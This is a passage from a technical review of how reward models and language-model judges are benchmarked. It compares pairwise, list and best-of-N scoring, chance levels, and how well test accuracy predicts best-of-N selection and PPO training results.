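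To vary quality, they collected several answers to each prompt, ranked them by gold reward and divided the ranking into bands. They drew the chosen answers from one band and the rejected answers from a lower one, and repeated the sampling 64 times for each combination of bands. For best-of-N selection, accuracy was most predictive when the chosen answers were middle-ranked and the rejected ones low-ranked. For PPO, it was most predictive when the chosen answers were high-ranked and the rejected ones middle-ranked.

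Wen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how strongly each method optimizes for reward. PPO changes the policy until it produces answers with high gold rewards, so the reward model must tell good answers from very good ones. Best-of-N selection optimizes less strongly, so mistakes about middling answers matter more. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. One test would be to increase N and see whether the answers that work best for testing selection then come from higher in the ranking.

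They also tried taking the test answers from the policy itself, which seems natural because the reward model will have to judge those answers in use. The figures are rank correlations between accuracy and the loss in policy quality, and higher values mean that accuracy predicts the loss better.

| Source of the test answers | Best-of-N selection | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, the policy itself | 0.64 | 0.65 |
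| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Original RewardBench answers | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The policy's own answers gave the best prediction for PPO and the worst for best-of-N selection. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation from resampling. When the researchers resampled the answers, results for the four single-model sources typically had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.05. The policy's lead over RewardBench's original answers for PPO is within that range. For selection, the policy's answers trail RewardBench's by 0.11, a larger gap, but RewardBench's designers also chose their pairs differently, so the mixture of source models may not be the reason.

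These results depend on ten closely related reward models whose errors came from flipped labels. Real reward models have other faults, such as a preference for long answers, and might need different test answers to expose them. Designers also have no gold reward to rank answers by, though RMB's ratings from 1 to 5 are a rough substitute. A designer could compare answers rated 3 with answers rated 1 to test for selection, and answers rated 5 with answers rated 3 to test for PPO. But the ratings come from GPT-4, whose errors may be most common among the good answers that matter most for PPO.

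## Scoring language-model judges on several candidates

A scalar reward model scores each answer once, and those scores determine every comparison among the four candidates. A language-model judge gives such scores only when testers ask for them, and how they prompt it can affect whether it passes an item.

In the train item, a judge that reads the tidy but mistaken "2 hours 25 minutes" by itself may overlook the error and rate it 9 out of 10, the same as the correct answer. That tie would earn the judge half a point. If the judge sees the two answers side by side, it may notice that they disagree, redo the subtraction and choose correctly, which would earn it a full point.

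### Four procedures and their chance levels

The simplest procedure is to put the question and all four answers in one prompt and ask the judge for the best one. A random pick is right 25% of the time.

Testers can instead have the judge rate each answer separately, say from 1 to 10, and pick the highest-rated answer. If the ratings are random, each answer is equally likely to come top, so the chance level is again 25%, provided that tied answers share the credit.

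A judge can also compare the chosen response with each of the three rejected ones in a separate prompt, passing the item only if the chosen response wins every time. A judge that guesses at random passes ½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5% of items. A scalar model that scores at random passes 25%, because its three comparisons share one score for the chosen response. Some testers also require the chosen response to win both when it comes first and when it comes second. A guessing judge then prefers it to a given rejected response in both orders a quarter of the time, so with k rejected responses it passes (1/4)^k of items, or 1.6% when k = 3.

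In a sequential knockout with four answers, the judge compares the first two, then compares the winner of each round with the next answer. If the judge guesses at random, a correct answer in first or second place has to win three comparisons and is chosen 12.5% of the time. In third place it has to win two (25%), and in last place only one (50%). The chance level is therefore 25% if the order is random, but 50% if the test always puts the correct answer last.

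The last column below shows results for a judge that prefers the correct answer in 76% of comparisons. The first two rows use the earlier bell-curve model, and the others assume the judge's errors are independent across comparisons.

| Procedure | Random guessing | Judge that wins 76% of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of four in a single prompt | 25% | 55% |
| Rate each answer alone, ties share credit | 25% | 55% |
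| Chosen against each rejected, one order | 12.5% | 44% |
| Chosen against each rejected, both orders | 1.6% | 19% |
| Sequential knockout, random order | 25% | 55% |

A judge with perfectly consistent preferences would get the same result from every procedure, because its top-ranked answer would always win. The procedures give different results only when a judge's verdicts conflict or its ratings tie.

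### Tied ratings

Ties are common when judges rate answers on a short scale. Malik and colleagues found that judges often give several of the four candidates the same rating. In RewardBench 2, a judge earns 0.5 points if the correct answer ties for the top rating with one wrong answer, 0.33 for a three-way tie and 0.25 for a four-way tie.

That rule gives the same average score as breaking ties at random, which is what a developer would have to do when using the ratings to select an answer. Other rules can change the chance level a lot:

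| Ratings from an uninformed judge | Ties count as failures | Ties share credit | Ties count as passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10, all equally likely | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| 7, 8 or 9, all equally likely | 11% | 25% | 44% |
| Always 8 | 0% | 25% | 100% |

If ties count as passes, a judge can score 100% by giving every answer the same rating. If they count as failures, a judge that rates in whole numbers is at a disadvantage against a scalar model, whose scores have many decimal places and almost never tie.

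### The order of the answers

Judges can favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of its content on 20% of four-candidate items and is right on 70% of the others. It will score 61% if the order is random, 76% if the correct answer always comes first, and 56% if it never does. Shuffling removes the systematic advantage, but the bias still keeps the judge's score below the 70% it achieves on the other items.

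When a judge makes separate comparisons, its score also depends on how testers shuffle the responses. A judge that always picks the first response would pass 12.5% of items if testers drew a new order for each of the three comparisons. If they used one order for all three, it would pass 50%, because the chosen response would win either every comparison or none. If each win had to hold in both orders, the judge would pass no items.

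In the prompts they used for RMB, Zhou and colleagues tell the judge to avoid position biases. Such an instruction may help, but finding out how often the verdict changes with the order of the candidates requires running both orders.

### Separate verdicts in RMB

RMB's formula gives a model 1 for each loser it ranks below the winner and 0 for each loser it doesn't, then multiplies these numbers to get the model's score on the list. Judges compare each loser with the winner separately, which puts them at a disadvantage to scalar models.

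The size of this handicap depends on list length. If we assume that half of the helpfulness lists have two losers and half have three, the normal curve comes within two points of the actual list score for all eight scalar models. The table uses the same mix to give two predictions for each of six judges, one treating the judge like a scalar model and the other treating its verdicts as independent.

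| Judge | Pairs | Lists, if scores were shared | Lists, if verdicts were independent | Lists, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8% | 71% | 65% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 67% | 60% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3% | 60% | 51% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 70.6% | 52% | 43% | 48.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.5% | 48% | 38% | 36.5% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 61.3% | 41% | 30% | 28.9% |

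Claude 3.5 Sonnet does about as well on the lists as a scalar model with the same pairwise accuracy. The two Llama judges lose slightly more than expected if their verdicts were independent, and the other three fall in between. So the procedure can account for the judges' larger losses on helpfulness, and it affects weak judges most. The two Skywork critics are exceptions, scoring five to six points above even the shared-score prediction.

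Prompt wording also affects list scores. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.5% to 46.9% but lowered Mistral-Large's from 67.8% to 65.9%. A longer list of criteria lowered Llama-2-70B-chat's score from 28.9% to 20.8%.

### Gemini's fall on harmlessness

On harmlessness, Gemini 1.5 Pro drops from 66.1% on pairs to 29.9% on lists. Several other models have nearly the same pairwise score:

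| Model | Type | Pairs | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | judge | 67.1% | 49.1% |
| InternLM2-20B-reward | scalar | 67.0% | 49.9% |
| ArmoRM | scalar | 66.3% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | judge | 66.1% | 29.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | judge | 65.3% | 26.7% |

If Gemini's verdicts were independent, it would score between about 36% and 41%, depending on how many of the lists have three losers. Separate verdicts could explain roughly half of the 20-point gap between Gemini and the scalar models, or somewhat more. But they don't always produce a gap, since Mixtral was tested the same way and scored about as well as the scalar models.

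Refusals do not seem to explain the rest of the fall from pairs to lists. Zhou and colleagues report that judges sometimes give neutral outputs on harmlessness because of their safety policies, but the published formula scores a neutral verdict as zero on both pairs and lists, so it lowers both scores. If a judge refuses to discuss certain topics at all, its failures are concentrated on a few prompts, which makes the fall smaller. If its refusals are scattered at random, they act like other independent errors, and the prediction stays at 36% to 41%.

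Neutral verdicts could explain the remaining gap if the scoring code treated the two formats differently. If a tenth of Gemini's verdicts were neutral, and each earned half a point on a pair but caused a whole list to be marked wrong, the expected score on an equal mix of two-loser and three-loser lists would be about 30%, almost exactly the published figure. This is a guess, and it contradicts the formula in the paper, but counting the neutral verdicts in Gemini's outputs would test it. Alternatively, the comparisons in the lists may be harder for Gemini than those in the pairwise set.

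The published averages also support the earlier suspicion of a copying error in the two Skywork critics' harmlessness scores. The printed scores give an average loss of 19.3 points across the 11 judges between pairs and lists, but Zhou and colleagues report 22.2. Raising each critic's pairwise score by about 16 points would produce the reported average and also reduce the standard deviation between models from 7.5 to the reported 6.9 points. The critics' list scores therefore seem to have been copied into the pairwise column, and their apparent advantage on harmlessness lists disappears.

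### Which published scores are comparable

Malik and colleagues tested each judge in two ways, by having it choose the best of four answers and by having it rate each answer separately, and reported the better result. Both procedures have a 25% chance level, so the judges' scores on the four-candidate domains can be compared with those of scalar models. Reporting the better of two results favours the judges slightly. If a judge were equally good at both procedures, and its average on each had a standard error of one point, the expected gain would be about half a point. Judges may have lost points on Safety, because some companies' filters can block the requests.

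*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) gives judges reusable written instructions called evaluation skills. It shuffles the four answers, puts them in one prompt and averages three runs. The chance level is 25%, as in RewardBench 2. However, the researchers dropped Ties and set aside 100 items from each remaining domain to develop the skills. That leaves only 60 test prompts in Precise Instruction Following, so a 45% score has a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 13 points. Averaging three runs reduces the randomness in the judge's verdicts but not the sampling error, because every run uses the same 60 prompts.

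Comparisons within that study are safer because every judge assessed the same items under the same procedure. On those 60 prompts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 45.0% to 76.1% when given a skill, a gain too large to be due to chance. The main table's figure of 89.89% for Rubric-ARM-8B with a skill on this domain needs correcting, because the average in the same row implies about 58.9%.

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that first identifies how two answers differ, then writes criteria for that pair and scores both answers on each criterion. The judge compares every pair in both orders. A preference counts only if both orders agree, and contradictory verdicts become "Same". A judge that flipped a coin for each comparison would produce 25% wins, 25% losses and 50% "Same". Its pairwise score would be 25% if "Same" counts as a failure and 50% if it earns half a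 point.

On RewardBench 2, the system scores 90.7% with Qwen3-235B as the judge, against 84.1% for the best scalar model in the same table. The meaning of that lead depends on how the pairwise verdicts are combined into a four-candidate result. If the chosen response had to beat all three others in both orders, the test was stricter for the judge than for the scalar model, and the 6.6-point lead probably understates the judge's advantage. A rule that gave credit for "Same" verdicts would be more lenient.

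The rule matters even more for weak scores. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B as the judge, the system scores 26.9% on Precise Instruction Following. That is barely above guessing if the chance level is 25%, but it shows real ability if the chance level is 1.6%, where it is equivalent to beating each rejected answer in both orders about 65% of the time.

The large judge scored 86.1% on RewardBench 2 when it rated each answer alone under the same general principles, 4.6 points less than when it compared answers. Jia and colleagues recommend comparisons partly for this reason. The gap was only 1.9 points on RM-Bench and 0.7 on JudgeBench, which both use pairs, so part of the RewardBench 2 gap may come from how the four-candidate results were scored.

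RMB's list scores can be compared fairly among scalar models or among judges. Comparing a scalar model with a judge is less fair, because the procedure itself can lower a judge's score by about ten points. Zhou and colleagues could avoid most of that loss by showing each judge the whole list in one prompt.

### How many calls each procedure needs

Comparing the chosen response with each rejected one works only in a test, where the testers already know which response is the chosen one. A developer selecting among unlabelled answers would need a knockout or comparisons between all pairs. The number of calls to the judge for N candidates is:

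| Procedure | Calls | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers in one prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rate each answer alone | N | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Chosen against each rejected, one order (tests only) | N − 1 | 3 | 7 | 31 |
| Chosen against each rejected, both orders (tests only) | 2(N − 1) | 6 | 14 | 62 |
| Knockout, one order | N − 1 | 3 | 7 | 31 |
| All pairs, one order | N(N − 1)/2 | 6 | 28 | 496 |
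| All pairs, both orders | N(N − 1) | 12 | 56 | 992 |

Besides the number of calls, the methods differ in how much the judge has to read. Separate comparisons repeat the same answers. With four candidates, comparing the chosen response with each of the others in both orders means reading 12 answers, compared with four in a single prompt. However, a single prompt with 32 long answers may be more than the judge can read accurately.

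*Beyond Rubrics* selects among eight sampled answers with what it calls hierarchical pairwise selection. If this works like a tennis draw, with one call per match, it takes seven calls in three rounds, and the matches in each round can run at the same time. A sequential knockout also takes seven calls, but each has to wait for the one before. In a four-answer draw, the correct answer needs two wins, so a judge that gets 76% of independent comparisons right would select it 58% of the time. The judges' RewardBench 2 scores in the same study come from a single prompt with four answers, so they don't measure the selection procedure.

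Reinforcement learning needs a score for every sampled answer, and comparing all pairs quickly takes too much computation. Jia and colleagues instead pick one answer from each group at random and compare all the others with it, which takes 15 comparisons for 16 answers instead of 120. Scoring still took 45% of the time in their training run, with the judge running on 128 GPUs.

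## Which test scores predict selection and training results

A test of reward models is useful if the models that score higher on it also lead to better answers. To check this, researchers run the test on a group of reward models, use each one for best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, and compare the two sets of results. They usually report a correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the results follow a straight line, while Spearman's compares only the rankings.

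Test scores generally predict selection better than they predict the results of reinforcement learning. There is much less evidence that extra rejected answers improve the prediction, because most benchmarks that added them also changed their prompts and answers.

### Ninety combinations with a known truth

With their ten reward models, Wen and colleagues had 90 combinations of a gold reward and an imperfect substitute. For each one, they calculated how much of the possible improvement the substitute achieved:

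$$\text{share achieved} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here J is the average gold reward, π₀ is the original policy, π is the policy optimized for the substitute, and π* is the policy optimized for the gold reward itself. If J starts at 1.0 and rises to 3.0 when the policy is optimized for the gold reward but only to 2.2 when it is optimized for the substitute, the substitute produced 60% of the possible improvement.

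Pairwise accuracy on RewardBench's original answers had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with selection results and 0.61 with PPO results. Kendall's correlation implies that, for two combinations chosen at random, the one with the more accurate substitute also gives the better result about 83% of the time for selection and 73% of the time for PPO.

Developers usually care most about whether the top-scoring reward model is the best choice. For each gold reward, Wen and colleagues ranked the nine policies and took the reciprocal of the rank of the policy from the most accurate substitute. The average was 0.63 for selection and 0.52 for PPO. It would be 1 if the most accurate substitute always produced the best policy, and about 0.31 if the substitute were chosen at random.

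These conditions favour the test, because the policy answered the same 2,733 prompts that the test used and the reward models differed only in their flipped labels. In further selection experiments, Wen and colleagues found a much lower correlation when reward models differed in their training data than when they differed in size. They also used publicly available reward models to pick among 32 answers to each prompt in MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. Models with higher RewardBench accuracy tended to produce better results, but models with similar accuracy could produce noticeably different ones.

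The PPO figure is also not reliable to two decimal places. In a later experiment on the penalty for drifting from the original policy, Wen and colleagues again ran PPO with the same reward models and no penalty. The Spearman correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.48, while Pearson's rose from 0.64 to 0.70. They don't explain the difference. If the two set-ups were otherwise identical, repeating PPO can change the correlation by more than 0.1, which is several times the effect of adding answers to the test.

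Accuracy predicts selection results better when the test pairs cover the same subject as the selection task. Accuracy on RewardBench's code pairs had a correlation of 0.72 with selection results on code but only 0.24 with those on mathematics. Accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with selection results on mathematics. PPO results did not show this pattern, and their correlation with accuracy on mathematics pairs was only 0.15 even for mathematics. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence each other during PPO training.

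### Why equal accuracy can give unequal results

In the simplest theory of reward-model errors, the score is the gold reward plus random noise that has nothing to do with the answer's quality. Wen and colleagues assumed that both follow normal curves and worked out how much of a policy's rise in score would be real. They solved the equations numerically, but the result simplifies to

$$\text{real share of the gain} = \cos^2\big(\pi(1-a)\big)$$

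where a is pairwise accuracy on random pairs of answers and π is the ordinary circle constant. A reward model with 60% accuracy would turn about 10% of its score gain into real improvement. At 75% accuracy the share is 50%, and at 90% it is about 90%.

In the experiments, some combinations fell well away from the curve predicted by this theory, which implies that two models with the same accuracy always give the same result. A developer therefore needs to know more than accuracy. With one gold model, the gold reward hardly dropped as selection became more intense, but with another it eventually dropped for nearly every substitute. Independent noise can't cause such a drop, although it can make gains smaller. A drop requires errors concentrated among the highest-scoring answers, and a developer can learn little about those errors from average accuracy over ordinary answers.

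### Five answers per prompt instead of two

Wen and colleagues also tested whether using more answers per prompt would improve the prediction. They prepared five answers to each prompt and compared several ways of scoring the reward models with a baseline that used two. The figures below are Spearman correlations, with the variation across 64 random draws of the test answers.

| Measure | Selection | PPO |
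|---|---|---|
| Two answers, pairwise accuracy | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
| Five answers, pairwise accuracy over all ten pairs | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| Five answers, gold reward of the top-scored one | 0.666 ± 0.020 | 0.670 ± 0.024 |
| Five answers, Chatterjee's rank correlation | 0.677 ± 0.026 | 0.688 ± 0.026 |

Going from two answers to five raised the correlation by 0.02 for selection and 0.03 for PPO, both smaller than the spread of the two-answer results. If the draws vary independently and are roughly normally distributed, a random two-answer test would still predict selection better than a random five-answer test about 31% of the time. The clearer benefit is that the spread shrank by more than half, so a five-answer test depends less on which answers its designers collected.

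The experiment is often relevant to the choice between pairwise and best-of-N tests, but the second row is still a pairwise test. It splits each set of five answers into ten pairs and averages over them, so its chance level is 50%. The third row is closer to a best-of-N test because it depends only on the answer the reward model scores highest. It gives full marks if that answer is the best of the five, zero if it is average, and partial credit in between.

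Those two rows use the same answers, so comparing them isolates the effect of scoring. Looking only at the top answer raised the correlation by 0.01 for selection and made no real difference for PPO, so the small improvement came mainly from having more answers. No row uses RewardBench 2's strict pass-or-fail rule, which discards more information than either of these measures.

RewardBench's original pairs had a higher correlation with selection, 0.75, than any measure in the table, but this does not show that two answers are better than five. The original pairs are one fixed set, in which the designers had picked a clearly better and a clearly worse answer, whereas the table averages over random draws from a different pool. The fair baseline for the five-answer tests is the correlation for random pairs in the first row, 0.635. The difference between 0.635 and 0.75 is between two sets of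 pairs, and it is almost six times as large as the gain from adding three answers. For PPO, the original pairs had a slightly lower correlation than the random ones, 0.61 against 0.64.

### The same number of answers or the same labelling effort

Using five answers per prompt also makes the test bigger, so Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison with the total number of answers held constant. Tests with more answers per prompt generally predicted both selection and PPO results better than tests with more prompts. The advantage shrank as the test grew, and the correlation levelled off in very large tests. They found a similar benefit with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy.

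This is likely because answers to the same prompt can all be compared with each other. Ten answers give five comparisons when arranged as five pairs, but 20 when arranged as two sets of five. Those 20 comparisons overlap, so they provide less information than 20 separate pairs, but apparently more than five.

Those extra comparisons require no extra labelling only if the order of the answers is already known. To account for the labelling work, Wen and colleagues simulated annotators who sort the answers by comparing two at a time and sometimes make mistakes. When the gold rewards of two answers differ by 0.5, for example, the simulated annotator prefers the better one 73% of the time. Wen and colleagues then gave each test the same number of comparisons. Sorting five answers takes about seven comparisons with an efficient method, so 700 comparisons could label 700 pairs or about 100 sets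 of five.

With this limit, more answers per prompt still helped to predict selection, but when the budget was small, the benefit faded quickly as the sets grew. More answers gave no significant benefit for predicting PPO results. Designers who pay annotators for each comparison therefore have little reason to build long ranked lists if they mainly want to predict PPO results. The simulation didn't cover best-of-N tests, which need less labeling than a full ranking because they only have to establish that one answer beats the others.

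### RMB and selection from five answers

Zhou and colleagues tested whether RMB's pairs or lists better predict how well reward models select answers on other benchmarks. Each scalar reward model chose among five answers, either all from one language model or each from a different one. They then scored the chosen answers on the difficult part of MixEval, which has reference answers, on Arena-Hard, which tests helpfulness, and on AdvBench, which tests resistance to harmful requests.

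Scores on both RMB formats had positive Spearman correlations with the results, and the correlations were generally stronger for best-of-N lists than for pairs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that best-of-N may be the better way to evaluate reward models. The original RewardBench correlated poorly with the same results.

The published scores suggest that the advantage of lists over pairs rests on very little. RMB's leaderboard contains eight scalar models, and the two formats put them in almost exactly the same order:

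| Model | Helpfulness, pairs | Helpfulness, lists | Harmlessness, pairs | Harmlessness, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7b | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| ArmoRM | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| InternLM2-7B-reward | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| InternLM2-20B-reward | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Tulu-v2.5-13B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

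(The helpfulness list score for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B is missing from the main results, but its overall average implies about 62.9%.)

On each half of the benchmark, switching from pairs to lists swaps only two neighbouring models in the ranking, and their scores are less than a percentage point apart in both formats. If the selection check used these eight models and their overall scores, only that swap could make one format predict selection better than the other. It could change a Spearman correlation by at most 0.17, or by only 0.02 if the two models were also neighbours in the selection results. On these rankings, then, the lists can't predict selection much better than the pairs, though a different set of models or scores could have produced larger differences.

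Zhou and colleagues also tried to improve the prediction by giving more weight to items on which two large language models gave consistent verdicts, but the correlation with selection didn't improve. They left out reinforcement learning because it is slow and unstable, so RMB provides no evidence about PPO.

### RewardBench 2 and selection from 16 answers

Malik and colleagues ran the largest selection study, which tested 113 reward models. They generated 16 answers to each prompt with Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small chat model, and had every reward model pick one. The prompts came from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, code, factual questions, reasoning, instruction following and general chat. The average score of the answers a reward model chose had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with its average score on RewardBench 2.

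The 95% sampling interval for the correlation across 113 models is roughly 0.82 to 0.91, so the relationship is strong for this group. Factuality was the most predictive domain, and Math was especially good at predicting results on mathematics and code. Focus and Ties were less predictive, but Malik and colleagues argue that they test skills none of the seven benchmarks measures directly and may still be valuable.

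Using a weak policy probably raised the correlation. Malik and colleagues first tried stronger chat models, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but too many of their 16 answers were correct. When nearly any choice is right, a good reward model can't do much better than a poor one. The 0.87 correlation therefore applies when the samples differ a lot in quality, and a developer whose policy already does well on most prompts should expect a weaker one.

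### Five tests of the same 17 models

Scores on the four-candidate test had a correlation of 0.87 with selection results, but a pairwise test might have done equally well. Malik and colleagues published data that allow a rough check. For 17 of their own reward models, they list scores on RewardBench 2 and four other tests, along with selection and PPO results.

Two of the other tests come from PPE, the benchmark by Frick and colleagues. Its human-preference set contains pairs of answers that users compared on the Chatbot Arena website. Its correctness set contains right and wrong answers to questions from five existing benchmarks. The Pearson correlations below are calculated from the published scores. The last column leaves out the three reward models that were trained on reversed preferences.

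| Test | Material | Selection, all 17 | Selection, without the 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | pairs | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| RewardBench 2 | mostly four candidates | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| RM-Bench | pairs | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| PPE, correctness | sampled right and wrong answers | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| PPE, human preference | pairs | 0.99 | 0.88 |

Across all 17 models, all five tests predict selection very well, though RewardBench 2 has the lowest correlation. This result has little bearing on practical use, because the three reversed models are so bad that any reasonable test ranks them last. Without them, RewardBench 2 predicts selection better than the original RewardBench but worse than two pairwise tests.

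With only 14 related models, the order of the five tests is uncertain. RewardBench 2's correlation of 0.65 has a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.9. PPE's correctness set has an advantage because it draws questions from MATH and IFEval, two of the seven benchmarks used for selection. PPE's human-preference set lacks this advantage but still has the highest correlation.

Malik and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.97 between RewardBench and RewardBench 2 across the 17 models, and it is still about 0.90 without the three reversed ones. For these models, changing from pairs to four candidates and replacing most of the material left the ranking largely the same, so the format itself is unlikely to have made the new benchmark a much better predictor.

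When the two benchmarks rank models incorrectly, training data seems to matter more than the number of candidates. A Tulu-based reward model trained only on the Skywork preference data scored 88.3% on RewardBench, almost ten points more than a similar model trained on the Tulu data, but did worse at selection, with 50.0% against 53.6%. RewardBench 2 also wrongly ranked the Skywork-trained model higher, by seven points. The two models scored almost the same on RM-Bench, and only the two PPE sets ranked them correctly.

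Kim and colleagues found the same gap between benchmarks in their mathematics experiments, where replacing both solutions in each pair improved the prediction far more than adding eight wrong solutions did. RewardBench predicted selection well for Wen and colleagues' ten models but badly for Zhou and colleagues' more varied ones. A high correlation depends on the group of reward models as well as on the test, and it is easiest to get when the group includes some very bad models.

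### PPO results level off

Malik and colleagues then used the 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before training. The table below shows some of the results. The selection and PPO columns average different benchmarks, so scores can be compared within each column but not between them.

| Reward model's base and training data | RewardBench 2 | Selection | PPO |
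|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct, Skywork and Tulu data | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B RL, Skywork and Tulu data | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Skywork data only | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Tulu data, one pass | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Tulu data, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Nine of the reward models came from the same Tulu family as the policy. Their training preferences included the Tulu data, and PPO used the prompts from that data. Within this group, reward models with higher RewardBench 2 scores did not produce better policies. Their scores range from 49.8 to 68.5, but their PPO results all lie between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best result came from a model that scored only 55.5.

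Results dropped when the reward model had a different origin from the policy. The three Llama-based models had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of the 17, but PPO with them reached only 54.5 to 56.4, and the lowest of these scores was barely above the starting point. Two Tulu-based models trained only on Skywork data reached 57.0 and 58.5. Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the original policy, and the gap remained.

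These groups make the overall correlation almost meaningless. Across all 17 models, RewardBench 2 has a correlation of 0.72 with the PPO results. Without the three reversed models, it is −0.72. The correlations for the other four tests also become negative, ranging from −0.29 for PPE's human-preference set to −0.81 for the original RewardBench. The models with a different origin happened to score well on the tests and badly in PPO, and 14 models are too few to separate the effects of origin and accuracy, so the negative correlations don't show that accuracy harms training.

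A low score is still a useful warning. The three reversed models gave PPO results of 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0, the last far below the untrained policy's result. For scores above a moderate level, Malik and colleagues advise developers to use the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model on their own base model instead of downloading the top model.

The Llama-based reward models are the clearest evidence that selection and training require different properties in a reward model. Selection used answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, and PPO started from the same model. Of the 17 reward models, the Llama-based ones gave the best selection results and, apart from the reversed models, the worst PPO results. Poor ranking of the policy's initial answers can't explain their poor PPO results, because they ranked those answers well.

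### Why a perfect ranking can train slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain how a reward model can rank answers perfectly and still be bad for training. With a perfect ranking, selection always returns the best sample available, but training can be slow if the scores are too close together.

Suppose a policy gives each of the four train answers a quarter of the time, and two reward models score them as follows. The answers are listed from best to worst, if we count the one with tidy working as the best wrong answer.

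| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours 35 minutes | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| 2 hours 25 minutes, with tidy working | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 3 hours 35 minutes | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| 2 hours 75 minutes | 0.00 | 0.5 |

Model A puts all six pairs in the right order. Model B ranks the wrong answers in reverse order and gets only three pairs right. Both return the correct answer if the samples include it. If all the samples are wrong, A returns the best of them and B returns the worst, so A is the safer choice for selection.

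In training, the push towards an answer is proportional to its probability multiplied by its score minus the average score. This is exact for a simplified policy that stores one adjustable number per answer. For the correct answer, A gives 0.25 × (0.03 − 0.015), or about 0.004. B gives 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.45), or about 0.11, 30 times as much, so the policy learns the correct answer much faster from B, even though B is the less accurate model.

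Razin and colleagues measure the separation by the variance of the reward model's scores for the policy's own answers. They prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls to an eighth, this minimum time doubles. The result holds for ordinary language models, although the proof assumes very small training steps and exact gradients. For the simplified kind of policy, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly.

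Multiplying all of model A's scores by 30 works if its scores are close together everywhere. But a reward model may give very different scores to answers that this policy never writes and nearly equal scores to the ones it does write. Its overall range would then look normal, and rescaling it to match other models wouldn't help. The same reward model can therefore suit one policy and not another.

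To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. A sixth ranked answers the same way as the gold reward but gave them scores that were closer together. They first put all the scores on a common scale.

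| Reward model | Score variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

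Training with the perfectly ranking reward model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes over the data, one of the imperfect models worked better than training on the gold reward directly. After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with score variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94.

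The correlation for accuracy is negative partly because one of the six models was designed to be perfectly accurate but slow. Six models are also too few to estimate the correlations precisely. High variance helps most early in training. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could start to fall, because the policy had begun to exploit their errors.

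In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the best reward model depended on which language model was being trained. RM-Gemma-2B's scores had the highest variance for every language model, and training with it raised the score it assigned the most. But it was inaccurate, so the gold reward didn't rise to match. A reward model used for training needs to rank responses reasonably well and separate their scores enough.

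Low variance in the scores of Llama-based reward models may explain their poor PPO results, but Malik and colleagues don't report this variance. Alternatively, the models may have been accurate on the policy's first answers but not on its later ones. Measuring the variance on the first answers and the accuracy on answers from halfway through training would help distinguish these explanations.

Adding rejected answers to a test can't reveal low variance in a reward model's scores, since both pairwise and best-of-N scoring ignore how far apart the scores are. But developers can measure the variance without labels by sampling several answers per prompt from their own policy and comparing the scores.

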